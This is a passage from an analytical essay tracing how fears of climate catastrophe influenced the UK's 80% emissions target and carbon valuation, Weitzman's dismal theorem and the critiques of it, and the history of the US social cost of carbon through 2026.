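The Climate Change Act of 2008 committed Britain to cut its emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, with legally binding five-year limits called carbon budgets. The campaign for the law began before the Review was published. Carter and Childs, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, trace the idea to a conversation on a stairwell at the environmental group Friends of the Earth in late 2004. Its campaigners drafted a bill and launched "The Big Ask" in May 2005, and volunteers collected postcards asking MPs to support it.

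David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, took up the environment to change his party's image. On 1 September 2006 he publicly called for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats did the same that day. By then 380 of the 646 MPs had signed a motion in support. David Miliband, the environment secretary, was unenthusiastic at first. Colleagues heard him say privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." In mid-October, more than two weeks before the Stern Review was published, he promised legislation.

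Ministers may well have known what the Review would say, since Stern was working for the Treasury. But a majority of MPs had already backed the idea of a climate bill, and the opposition was demanding one. Carter and Childs list the Review among several things that built pressure for it, along with new climate science, Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and rising public concern. They credit the Review with adding an economic argument to the scientific one. Childs worked for Friends of the Earth and helped run the campaign, so he had an interest in the campaign's reputation, but the dates support their account. MPs passed the bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

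Concern about catastrophe more clearly influenced the size of the target. The government's first draft, in March 2007, aimed for a 60% cut. Friends of the Earth wanted 80%, as did more than 80 Labour MPs in June 2008. Ministers asked the new Committee on Climate Change, an independent advisory body, to decide whether 60% was enough.

The committee set two conditions, which the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) describes in *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009). The central estimate of warming in 2100 should be as close as possible to 2°C, and the chance of reaching 4°C should be below 1%. The committee chose the second condition because warming above 4°C could have catastrophic effects that are very hard to value. It then looked for global emissions paths that met both conditions, worked out Britain's share, and recommended an 80% cut, which the government accepted.

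This is a tail argument in a strict sense, with a stated probability and outcome. It also supplies the figure for acceptable risk that Baer had found missing from the 2°C limit. How much it changed the target is uncertain, because both conditions called for deep cuts and campaigners were already pressing for the same number. The committee based its conditions on climate science, not on Stern's damage estimates. Its chairman did cite the Review in his interim advice, but on the cost of cutting emissions. He put that cost at 1 to 2% of GDP in 2050 and noted that Stern's estimate was of the same order (quoted in LSE's *Climate Change Act briefing note*, 2014).

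### A carbon value without the damage

Stern's estimates more directly affected the carbon value that officials used to appraise roads, power stations and regulations. The British government had recommended a social cost of carbon since 2002. In December 2007, *The Social Cost Of Carbon And The Shadow Price Of Carbon* (Price, Thornton and Nelson, 2007) introduced a replacement based on the Review, set at £25.50 a tonne for 2007 and rising by 2% a year above inflation.

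That was about $50 at the time, well below Stern's $85. Officials had used his estimate for a world that keeps greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, where an extra tonne does less harm because the planet is cooler. They reasoned that a value based on unchecked emissions might lead Britain to do more than its share. But their price assumed the world would meet the 550 target, and it was not necessarily high enough to bring about the emissions cuts required.

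In July 2009 DECC stopped using damage estimates in everyday appraisal. It instead set the carbon value at the cost of the last and most expensive tonne of cuts needed to meet Britain's targets. For emissions outside the EU's carbon market, the new value was £60 a tonne in 2020. Emissions inside and outside the market would share a value of £70 in 2030 and £200 in 2050, with a range of 50% either way. The old value would have reached only about £33 in 2020, £40 in 2030 and £60 in 2050, before adjusting for two years of inflation.

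Officials gave several reasons for moving away from damage-based estimates. Estimates of the social cost ranged from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon. A value based on damage might not deliver the cuts that the law now required, and even a perfect estimate of global damage would not reflect the share of the effort that Britain had accepted in negotiations. Officials also called tipping points "one key argument for a move away from marginal damage cost estimates". Stern had tried to include the risk of catastrophe in the price of carbon, but the government concluded that a damage-based price could not account for it. From then on, that risk would influence appraisals through the emissions target.

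The outside reviewers disagreed about the change. Watkiss (2009), in *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation*, accepted it as pragmatic, since ministers had not based the targets on the social cost. Hamilton (2009), in *Comments on Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, objected that an appraisal without an estimate of damage was closer to financial analysis than to economic analysis. Helm (2009), in *Peer Review Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, thought the new method was right for finding the cheapest way to meet a target, but that the social cost was still relevant to questions of efficiency. DECC kept damage estimates as one input to ministers' decisions on the targets.

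The British government still uses the 2009 approach, and the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (December 2025) gives the uncertainty of damage estimates as one reason.

Stern's allowance for catastrophe reached the second level of influence because it raised an official number, but that number lasted only 19 months. The committee's 1% condition probably reached the third level, as a stated reason for the 80% target. The target then reached the fourth level, because Conservative ministers kept it after 2010 and tightened it to net zero in 2019.

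## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the economists' dispute, 2007 to 2014

In October 2007 Weitzman submitted a paper that tried to formalize the fear of disaster he had seen behind the Stern Review. The paper appeared in February 2009, and its main result, the dismal theorem, started an argument that occupied climate economists for several years. His opponents mostly accepted the mathematics but disputed the assumptions, and by the end he agreed with much of what they said.

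### How the value becomes infinite

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee people in the future one extra unit.

That depends on how well off future people will be. *Marginal utility* is the benefit a person gets from one more unit of consumption, which is small for the rich and large for the destitute. In Weitzman's formula it equals C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η is risk aversion. With η at 2, marginal utility is 4 if consumption has halved, 100 if it has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 if it has fallen to a hundredth. Nobody knows C, so the value of the extra unit is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, multiplied by a discount factor for time.

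Weitzman worked with Y, the logarithm of C, so that marginal utility becomes e^(−ηY). If Y follows a bell curve and economists know its mean μ and standard deviation s, average marginal utility is exp(−ημ + ½η²s²), which is finite but extremely sensitive to s. With η at 2, the factor that depends on s is exp(2s²), which is about 7 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and about 66 million when s is 3.

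In practice nobody knows s, so people have to infer it from a limited record. Weitzman modelled that record as n observations of Y, each loosely representing the result of a scientific or economic study. People also need a starting belief about s. Weitzman chose a probability density that declines as s^(−k) because that form does not favour any particular scale. The observations make a very large s much less likely, but the density there still declines as a power of s, now s^(−(n+k)). A spread far greater than anything in the record therefore remains possible, though very improbable.

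The value of the extra unit is therefore the average of exp(2s²) over all possible values of s, with weights that decline as a power of s. The exponential grows faster than any power of s declines, so the average is infinite. More observations make the weights decline as a steeper power, but the average is still infinite.

Averaging over the unknown s turns the forecast for Y from a bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost identical in the middle but has a power-law tail. After ten observations, with the most common choice of starting belief (k = 1), the chance of an outcome ten observed standard deviations below the mean is about one in 1.3 million. With a bell curve of known spread, it would be one in 130 sextillion (130 followed by 21 zeros).

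Weitzman proved the result for almost any starting curve, and for any utility function in which people remain averse to risk as consumption approaches zero. It also holds at any discount rate, because a discount factor multiplied by infinity is still infinity. If he was right, the discount rate in the Stern Review, which economists had debated for two years, was the wrong number to focus on.

### A floor under consumption

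An infinite value can't guide policy, so Weitzman assumed a floor on consumption, below which people die and marginal utility stops rising.

He set the floor by analogy with the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If people would give up 0.1% of their consumption to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, a statistical life is worth 100 times their consumption, which is roughly what studies find. Weitzman needed the equivalent value for civilisation, or for life on Earth. He presumed it was much higher but had no estimate.

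When η is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, where λ (lambda) is the value of civilisation per person as a multiple of consumption. Weitzman calculated that if λ is 1,000, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 1-in-200 chance of ruin. The other rows below apply his formula to a lower and a higher λ.

| Value of civilisation (λ) | Floor, as share of today's consumption | Marginal utility at the floor | Share of consumption worth giving up |
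|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 million | 98% |

No evidence could tell a government which row to use. Formally, the theorem is that, for any given amount of data, the value of the extra unit grows without limit as λ grows. For a fixed λ, enough data would eventually bring the value to its true level, but the climate record is so short that the choice of λ can decide the answer.

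*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses earthquakes to explain the problem. A planner deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then check the answer against the worst in 1,000 years and in 10,000. Usually the safe distance soon stops changing much. Under the theorem's conditions, it would keep growing as the planner considered rarer earthquakes, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, and there would be no best policy.

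### An infinite price for the first unit

Several critics thought the result had little bearing on policy even if it was correct. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, pointed out that Weitzman had priced only the first, infinitesimal unit of consumption that people carry into the future. An infinite price for that unit means only that they should carry forward more than nothing. Once they have set aside 1% of today's consumption, nobody in the future can have less than that, so marginal utility cannot exceed 10,000 times today's level (with η at 2) and the value of a further unit is finite.

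Nordhaus added that the theorem does not include any policies. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, for example, the possibility of one should not affect what governments do, however terrible it would be.

Antony Millner of the London School of Economics reviewed the whole dispute in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He was not persuaded by the argument about the first unit, because it assumes that people can send consumption to the future with certainty. Cutting emissions changes the odds of a catastrophe but does not guarantee that anything will be left.

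He therefore worked out a version in which emissions cuts change the distribution of warming. If the probability density of a warming of T falls as T^(−g) at high temperatures, and consumption falls as T^(−γ), expected welfare is finite only if g is greater than 1 + γ(η − 1). Roe and Baker's reasoning about feedbacks gives a g of 2, and γ is also 2 in DICE, so expected welfare has no lower limit if η exceeds 1.5, which is only moderate risk aversion. With the much steeper damage function Weitzman proposed in 2010, the threshold for η is about 1.15. Unless emissions cuts make the tail thinner, the problem arises under every policy.

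### How fat the tail is

Other critics attacked Weitzman's probabilities, which were easy to criticize. He had averaged the temperatures that 22 published studies of climate sensitivity each gave a 5% chance of exceeding, and got 7°C. From the same studies, he judged the chance of more than 10°C to be roughly 1%. He then raised the feedback fraction by 0.067 to allow for the carbon that warming soils and permafrost would release, which turned 7°C into 11.5°C and 10°C into 22.6°C. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

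Nordhaus thought the procedure was wrong as well as crude. A weak study reports a wide range because it has little data, and averaging its upper limit with that of a strong study discards much of what the strong one found. He thought Weitzman should have combined the studies' distributions before calculating an upper limit.

Nordhaus also suggested cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. He based this ceiling on ice from Vostok in Antarctica, which records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. The two rise and fall together, partly because carbon dioxide warms the planet and partly because a warmer planet releases carbon dioxide. The correlation therefore exaggerates the warming effect of carbon dioxide, so it can serve as an upper bound.

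However, the theorem is about harm, and a limit on temperature does not limit harm. Millner made this point against a more sophisticated version of the objection, which holds that the planet takes longer to reach its final temperature when climate sensitivity is higher, so there is a maximum warming by any given date even if there is none in the long run. Millner accepted the physics, but the maximum rises with time, and the standard damage functions leave people with something to consume at any temperature, even one at which blood would boil. If consumption instead reaches zero at some temperature, and there is any chance of reaching that temperature, the infinite loss returns for any η of 1 or more, even without a fat tail.

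Critics also questioned Weitzman's starting belief about s, since its power-law form helps to produce the power law in the forecast. Millner noted that another respected method of representing ignorance gives an exponential starting belief, which removes the power-law tail. The infinity can remain, however, because exp(2s²) also grows faster than an exponential declines.

Nordhaus came closest to testing the tail against evidence. He collected output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and measured how far it fell over ten-year periods. Output fell by more than 50% in 1.1% of his observations. The tail of the falls followed a power law with an exponent of about 4. He estimated that even with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

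The evidence is useful but limited. In the worst cases, where output fell by more than 70%, the exponent was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. A country whose economy collapses can still import food, receive aid and send people abroad, but the world as a whole cannot. Nordhaus also measured the tail in consumption itself, whereas Weitzman's power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which gives a much fatter tail.

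Millner concluded that the objections about policy and about probabilities were formally correct for Weitzman's published model, but that modest changes to the model restored the result.

### How bad ruin is

He viewed the objections to the utility function differently. Nordhaus imagined a killer asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function with no floor, people should pay that sum even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. In practice, societies accept tiny extinction risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

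Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, objected to unlimited marginal utility and put a ceiling on it in a 2011 article. This removes the infinity, and Millner reports that, depending on where the ceiling is, a fat tail can even be better than a thin one.

In Weitzman's figures, if greenhouse gases level off at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the fat-tailed curve gives a 25% chance of at least 5°C of warming and the thin-tailed curve gives 29%. The fat-tailed curve gives the higher chance only for more extreme warming, such as 10°C or more. Someone who thinks 5°C is about as bad as things can get should therefore prefer the fat-tailed curve.

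Millner thought these objections to the utility function succeeded. He showed that a smooth function can do the same job as a ceiling if people's relative risk aversion falls to zero as their consumption does. This function has an extra parameter, ν (nu), which controls how bad total destitution is. In an example with a very fat tail, the value of the extra unit changed by a factor of about 100 million as ν went from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changed as ν rose above 1.

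The infinity was therefore a product of one convenient formula. But someone still has to choose ν, and that choice is a judgement about how much worse extinction is than poverty. Millner doubted Nordhaus's suggestion that small budgets for asteroid defence reveal society's view on this. If a planner adds up the welfare of people with different attitudes to risk, the total loss can be infinite even when each person's loss is finite, because a few extremely cautious people dominate the sum.

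He also pointed out that Weitzman and his critics had assumed consumption could fall to almost nothing without anyone dying. He suggested a measure of welfare that depends on both the number of people alive and how well they live. Catastrophes usually count for less on this measure, because few people are left to experience them. Not everyone will accept that as a reason to worry less about extinction.

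### Testing the models

The theorem concerns a model with two periods and one uncertain quantity, while officials use much larger models. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, checked whether the three best-known of these behave as Weitzman described. They ran DICE, PAGE and FUND 100,000 times each with varying inputs and estimated the *tail index* of the resulting social cost of carbon, which is the power at which the probability of higher values declines. If the index is below 1, the average does not exist, so the average of the runs would never settle, however many times an official ran the model.

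| Tail index by rate of pure time preference | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

These figures use an η of 1, and those for PAGE and FUND give extra weight to losses in poor regions. Without that weight, FUND's index at 1% is almost exactly 1. The results from DICE and PAGE do not support the theorem at any of the discount rates, and those from FUND support it only at the lower ones. The discount rate matters because the most extreme losses in FUND come late. At the constant rates the US government was then using (2.5%, 3% and 5%), Anthoff and Tol did not find a tail heavy enough to make the average meaningless, although FUND's index at 2.5% was only 1.03.

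The results reflect the models more than the climate. PAGE draws its uncertain inputs from ranges with fixed ends, so a thin tail is almost guaranteed. Anthoff and Tol attribute the difference between DICE and FUND to how each model applies damage. DICE reduces consumption by a percentage, while FUND subtracts an amount that can approach total consumption.

They also applied the test to 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. The index was about 1.2, with a margin of error that included values below 1, so they could not reject the theorem. But part of the spread in those estimates comes from economists' disagreements about discounting rather than uncertainty about what will happen.

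### What Weitzman came to claim

Weitzman ruled out unlimited spending in the original paper, though people who heard only that the theorem put an infinite price on climate change could easily think he wanted it. In one version of his model, the amount worth paying to remove the uncertainty approached 100% of consumption, but he wrote that this did not mean anyone should spend that much on the problem.

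Weitzman's recommendations were modest. He wanted economists to study extreme outcomes more and the most likely outcomes less, and to simulate losses of up to 99% of consumption before ignoring anything worse. He wanted serious research on emergency geoengineering, such as putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. He also asked his colleagues to stop presenting their cost-benefit estimates as accurate and objective.

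One objection was that the same reasoning applies to every imaginable disaster. Weitzman listed several, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, and accepted that each might deserve its own analysis, but he still thought climate change stood out. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to put the chance of a giant impact very low, roughly 10,000 times lower than his 1% chance of 20°C of warming. The comparison depends on that 1%, the crudest number in the paper.

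By 2011, Weitzman was calling infinity "a side show". He argued that the main problem was that finite answers depend on details nobody can check, and he illustrated this with a deliberately rough calculation. Americans value a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 800 parts per million of CO2, his fat-tailed curve put the chance of 10°C of warming at about one in 20. If 10°C meant the death of humanity, each person should therefore be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid that risk. He added that the calculation had serious flaws. The long delay before any such disaster would lower the figure, and the loss of humanity, not just one person, would raise it. He was confident that fat tails favoured deeper emissions cuts than the standard models did, but he could not say how much deeper.

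Weitzman was blunter in his last contribution to the dispute, *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013). He called the theorem "an absurd result" because no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, so something had to be wrong with the model. He admitted that he had no good answer to why the probability of catastrophe should decline as a power law, and he described Millner's assessment as fair. He still kept the theorem as a "cautionary tale", and thought that analysts should not leave out the tail just because they do not know how fat it is.

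In a 2013 article, Pindyck concluded that we learn "very little" about climate policy from the models. He argued that modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, and that their damage functions have no real basis in theory or data. The models therefore give no information about the possibility of a catastrophe, which he thought mattered most for the social cost of carbon. Weitzman cited him as one of several economists who considered that possibility essential to the analysis. Although the two had disagreed about fat tails, they agreed that the standard estimates left out the main reason for concern. Their criticism undermines low estimates of the carbon price, but also high ones, including any meant to account for a catastrophe.

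The US working group that set a federal carbon value in 2010 discussed the theorem, and Weitzman later presented a simpler form of the argument to general readers in the book *Climate Shock*. On its own, the theorem reached only the first level of influence. Officials could not use an infinite value in an appraisal, and Weitzman did not offer a finite one he was willing to defend.

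## The US social cost of carbon, 2010 to 2026

US officials needed a finite value for carbon emissions because a court had rejected a value of zero. In November 2007 a federal appeals court sent a fuel economy standard back to the Department of Transportation, which had not considered the value of the carbon dioxide emissions that the standard would prevent. The judges wrote that estimates of this value varied but that it was "certainly not zero", as the EPA quotes the final version of their opinion, from 2008.

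At the time, agencies chose their own values. According to the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010), the Department of Transportation used $2 a tonne for harm to Americans and $33 for harm to the world in one rule, and proposed $7 in another. The Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20, and the EPA's preliminary averages were $40 and $68. In 2009 the Obama administration asked a group from twelve agencies and White House offices to agree on one set of values. The group's interim central value was $19, the midpoint between the published models' averages of $5 and $33 at two discount rates.

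### Four values for one tonne

The working group used three existing models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, and did no research of its own on climate damage. It ran each model with the same three discount rates, five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, and probability curve for climate sensitivity. It ran each combination 10,000 times with random draws, pooled the results with equal weight for each model and scenario, and published four values. For a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars, the average was $4.7 at a 5% discount rate, $21.4 at 3% and $35.1 at 2.5%. The fourth value, $64.9, was the 95th percentile at 3%, which one run in 20 exceeded.

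The White House's guidance to analysts was to assume, in general, that society is not averse to risk. But the group thought people might pay extra to avoid unlikely, very large losses, and wrote that this concern had "largely motivated" the fourth value.

A percentile is a crude substitute for risk aversion. If the worst 5% of runs had been ten times worse, the average would have risen sharply, but the 95th percentile would still have been $64.9. The percentile therefore can't distinguish a fat tail from a thin one, the distinction that mattered most to Weitzman.

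To decide how much extreme warming to allow in the models, the group also compared four curves for climate sensitivity, all with a median of 3°C and two-thirds of the probability between 2 and 4.5°C. It chose the one with the longest tail, which Roe and Baker had derived from uncertainty about feedbacks. That curve gives a 5% chance of more than 7.1°C. For the others, the equivalent threshold is between 5.2 and 6.0°C. The group then excluded values above 10°C.

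Without the cap, the curve that fits the group's percentiles has roughly 8% of its probability above 10°C. That includes about 2% where warming causes at least as much further warming through feedbacks, and the formula gives no finite answer. Weitzman had put the chance of exceeding 10°C at about 1%, so there was a case for trimming the curve, but a capped curve can't have a fat tail in the strict sense.

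The results also depended on how the three models treated catastrophe. The figures below are averages over the group's five scenarios at a 3% discount rate.

| Model | Treatment of catastrophe | Average | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Adds an expected loss based on a survey of experts | $28 | $56 |
| PAGE | A random event that becomes likelier above a threshold | $30 | $112 |
| FUND | None | $6 | $35 |

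DICE and PAGE give nearly the same average, but PAGE's 95th percentile is twice DICE's. PAGE draws many of its inputs at random, including the size of a catastrophe, while the group varied only climate sensitivity in DICE. Much of the $64.9 therefore probably came from PAGE2002, the version Stern had used, and from its catastrophe formula, which its modellers had called a guesstimate.

The group discussed the dismal theorem and Nordhaus's objections to it. It cited one study that found the allowance for catastrophe could be large but depended heavily on the shape of the curves, and another, by Pindyck, that mostly found a modest allowance. It concluded that officials needed more research before they could account for such risks in regulatory analysis.

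### Update, withdrawal and return

In 2013 the group switched to newer versions of the three models but kept its discount rates, scenarios and climate sensitivity curve. After small corrections, the central value for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $51 in 2020 dollars, up from about $32. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reviewed the process and found that the group had worked by consensus, relied on existing studies and models, and disclosed the limitations. Working this way made the number easier to defend, but it also meant that the group could not include the cost of a catastrophe that the published models left out.

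The group asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for advice in 2015. In an interim report, the Academies advised against another quick update of the old models. In their final report, in January 2017, they recommended replacing the models with four separate components, for the economy and emissions, the climate, damage, and discounting. Each component would account for its own uncertainty, so that errors could compound from one to the next as they might in reality.

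Two months later President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its documents. The EPA kept the old models but counted only harm within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%, which gave values of about $1 to $7 a tonne. At 7%, a loss of $100 a century from now counts as 12 cents today, so even a very large disaster in the next century hardly affects the result. Counting only domestic harm also excludes some of the ways a catastrophe abroad could harm Americans. The working group had estimated the US share of global damage at 7% to 23%, called that range "highly speculative", and noted that it omitted the effects of migration and political instability abroad.

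In 2021 the Biden administration restored the old values on an interim basis, including the 95th-percentile value of $152. It asked a new working group to update them along the lines the Academies had recommended.

### How $51 became $190

Economists outside government had already started on the new model. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, put the social cost of a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020 at $185, with 90% of their results between $44 and $413. They traced the increase from the $44 given by Nordhaus's DICE model by replacing its parts in stages. New climate and economic projections, with discounting that started at 3%, raised the estimate to $59. New estimates of damage raised it to $80. Reducing the starting discount rate to 2% raised it to $185.

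By that calculation, the lower discount rate accounts for 74% of the increase. The share depends on the order of the steps, because lowering the discount rate adds more dollars when the estimated damage is already high. The EPA cites a run of the same model with the 2% rate and the old DICE damage function, which gave $152 (matching the official 95th-percentile value only by coincidence). With that run, the last two steps can be taken in the opposite order.

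| Change | Damage updated first | Discount rate updated first |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | $44 | $44 |
| New projections | +$15 | +$15 |
| New damage estimates | +$21 | +$33 |
| Discount rate from 3% to 2% | +$105 | +$93 |
| Result | $185 | $185 |

In either order, the discount rate accounts for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the increase. The case for 2% was based mostly on financial markets, where interest rates had fallen for decades, though a survey of academic economists also supported a rate of about 2%. A lower rate does give more weight to disasters in the distant future, but the case for it didn't depend on a fat tail.

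The EPA published its own update in November 2023, alongside a rule on pollution from oil and gas production. The update averaged three different estimates of damage. The result for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $120 at a starting discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%.

Most of the EPA's value came from ordinary harm. Two of its three damage estimates can be split by type. For a tonne emitted in 2030, at a 2% discount rate, the first totals $233, including $179 from temperature-related deaths and $47 from lost labour productivity. The second totals $219, including $104 from deaths and $103 from farming losses. Coastal damage, which includes the effects of melting ice sheets, accounts for $3 of the first and $2 of the second.

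### Risk aversion in the formula

The EPA dropped the 95th-percentile value in 2023 because its analysts could now include risk aversion in the calculation itself. They discounted each of 10,000 simulated futures at its own rate, so that harm counted for more in futures where people were poorer. The rate came from the Stern Review's formula, ρ + ηg, where ρ is pure time preference and g is growth in consumption per person in that future. In the central case, ρ was 0.2% and η was 1.24. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2.7%, and a $100 loss in a century counts as about $7. If growth is only 1%, the rate is 1.4% and the same loss counts as about $24.

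To explain what this does to the result, the agency split the value of a tonne into three terms. For each future year, before discounting for time, the value is approximately

u′(c̄)·D + ½·u‴(c̄)·D·Var(c) + Cov(u′(c), d)

divided by the marginal utility of consumption today. Here c is consumption per person, c̄ is its average, d is the damage that the tonne does in that year, and D is the average of d. The function u′ is marginal utility. It rises as people become poorer, and u‴ measures how much that rise speeds up.

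The first term is expected damage. The second, the *precautionary* term, is positive because future incomes are uncertain, and a loss of income raises the value of an extra dollar by more than an equal gain lowers it. The third, the *insurance* term, raises the social cost of carbon if an extra tonne does most harm in futures where people are poor, and lowers it if the harm is greatest where they are rich.

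Suppose people in 2100 are equally likely to have half or one and a half times the average expected consumption, and that the tonne does $10 of damage on average. The table values that damage in dollars for someone with average consumption. The first column of results uses the EPA's central η, and the second uses an η of 5.

| Damage if people are poor / if they are rich | Value, η = 1.24 | Value, η = 5 |
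|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | $14.8 | $161 |
| $15 / $5 | $19.2 | $240 |
| $5 / $15 | $10.4 | $81 |

In the first row, the damage is the same in both futures, so the insurance effect is zero and precaution adds $4.8 to the expected $10. The insurance effect adds another $4.4 in the second row and subtracts $4.4 in the third.

The case in the third row is a serious possibility. A richer world has more to lose, and its people will pay more to avoid a given harm, so the damage from a tonne tends to grow with the economy. The EPA warned that ignoring such a link could make the estimate too high. The insurance term in its formula can therefore lower the price of carbon. Advocates of the insurance argument say that insurance justifies a higher price because they have in mind a climate disaster that itself makes people poor, as in the second row.

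The choice of η matters even more, as the right-hand column shows. The EPA used values of 1.02, 1.24 and 1.42 for starting discount rates of 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%. It set these, together with ρ, to match data on interest rates, but acknowledged research suggesting that people's behaviour towards risk implies an η between 2 and 10. In this formula, η describes both how people compare the present with a richer future and how they compare a safe outcome with a gamble. A higher η would therefore also raise the discount rate, as in Stern's model, so the table overstates its effect on the official figure. Some economists use functions that separate the two attitudes, but the EPA judged these too new and complex for official use. It said that its own values probably understated what people would pay to reduce the risk.

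The highest of the three official prices, $340, comes from the lowest η, so it makes the least allowance for people's dislike of risk. It is high because distant losses are hardly discounted.

### Tipping points left out

Risk aversion can only increase the weight of disasters that are in the model. The EPA's climate model captured a few large feedbacks indirectly, such as Arctic sea ice loss, but the agency's analysts were unsure how well it represented thawing permafrost or dieback of the Amazon forest. The model left out the release of methane frozen under the seabed, and it included ice sheet collapse only in its estimates of sea level.

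Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, estimated how much such omissions might affect the social cost of carbon. They reviewed 52 papers on the economics of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the Earth system changes in a self-reinforcing way. They combined the models with some basis in physics into a single model covering eight tipping points. Including all eight raised the average social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide by 24.5%, from $52.03 to $64.80.

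The increases were skewed across runs. The median was 18.8% and the 75th percentile was 22.5%, so the average was higher than the increase in more than three-quarters of the runs. The 99.5th percentile was 132.2%. (The EPA's summary of the paper gives the wrong percentiles for the last two figures.) When Dietz and colleagues raised η from 1.5 to 2, the average increase grew to 58.2%, but the median rose only to 22.0%. A few very bad runs accounted for most of the difference, as in the calculations with PAGE more than a decade earlier.

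More than half of the 24.5% came from methane under the seabed, the least certain of the eight. Its estimated effect ranged from 4.1% to 49.2%, depending on how much methane escaped. Dieback of the Amazon added just 0.1%, because the model counted the carbon released but not the loss of the forest itself. A slowdown of the Atlantic current that warms Europe reduced the cost by 1.4%, because it would offset some warming there. The model left out the slowdown's effect on rainfall.

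Across all the assumptions that Dietz and colleagues varied, the social cost of carbon rose by an average of 42.8%, and it at least doubled in roughly one run in ten. In a 2022 reply to critics, they called their estimates "a probable lower bound".

Adding 24.5% to the EPA's $190 would give about $237, though this is only a rough guide because the EPA's model already included some of the same effects. In 2024 Frances Moore and colleagues reached a higher average, $283 a tonne, by combining published estimates with a survey of the researchers who had produced them, who thought the estimates in the literature were too low overall. The disputed part of the calculation was therefore large, but even the higher estimates were far below the unlimited cost of the dismal theorem.

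### Whether the number changed any rules

By 2022 the government had used the social cost of carbon to analyze more than 60 major regulations, according to Rennert and colleagues. It had also been a basis for federal carbon capture tax credits and state payments to nuclear power stations. But Hahn and Ritz's study of the early rules showed that wide use is weak evidence of influence.

Nearly all the policies Hahn and Ritz studied had benefits above their costs even with carbon valued at zero, so a higher value could not have changed that result. Over half were efficiency standards for products such as electric motors and dishwashers, which save energy as well as carbon. The few exceptions were limits on hazardous pollutants that the law required regardless of cost. A carbon value that accounted for the tail could therefore have mattered only where an agency was choosing between a stricter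 and a weaker version of the same rule. Hahn and Ritz also doubted that the carbon value had affected which subjects agencies regulated, since laws and court decisions mostly determine that.

They studied rules issued up to April 2013, when the central value was still in the $20s. A value of $190 could have decided the outcome of more rules, but the White House withdrew that figure about 18 months after the EPA published it, which left the government little time to find out.

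### Withdrawal and the end of the endangerment finding

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an order that again disbanded the working group. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes a Congress already divided over the metric. Some members doubted that the method followed federal guidance, while others thought the estimates were outdated and too low. Lee Zeldin, the new EPA administrator, blamed the metric for costly rules, and the agency said it was "revisiting" the metric.

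The White House went further in May. Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, sent agencies a memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), repeating the order's claim that the calculation suffers from "logical deficiencies" and "a poor basis in empirical science". He told agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless their governing laws plainly required it, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. Where the law did require it, they were to do the minimum and count only domestic effects. Clark expected such cases to be "few to none", according to Argus Media, and gave as one reason that the uncertainties "are too great".

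Weitzman had seen the same uncertainty as a reason to do more about climate change, but the memo cites it as a reason to leave the harm out of the calculation, which in practice values the harm at zero. The appeals court had rejected a value of zero in 2007, though its ruling concerned one agency's fuel economy standard and may not bind other agencies.

The government then removed the legal basis for many of the rules. In 2009 the EPA had formally concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This *endangerment finding* required the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles and supported later rules for other sources. The EPA repealed it in February 2026 on the ground that the Clean Air Act did not give it the authority to regulate greenhouse gases for this purpose. The agency did not rely on a rival estimate of the risk, although the Energy Department had published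 a report in 2025 that played down the dangers of warming. Even a very high estimate of the chance of catastrophe would not have answered the EPA's legal objection.

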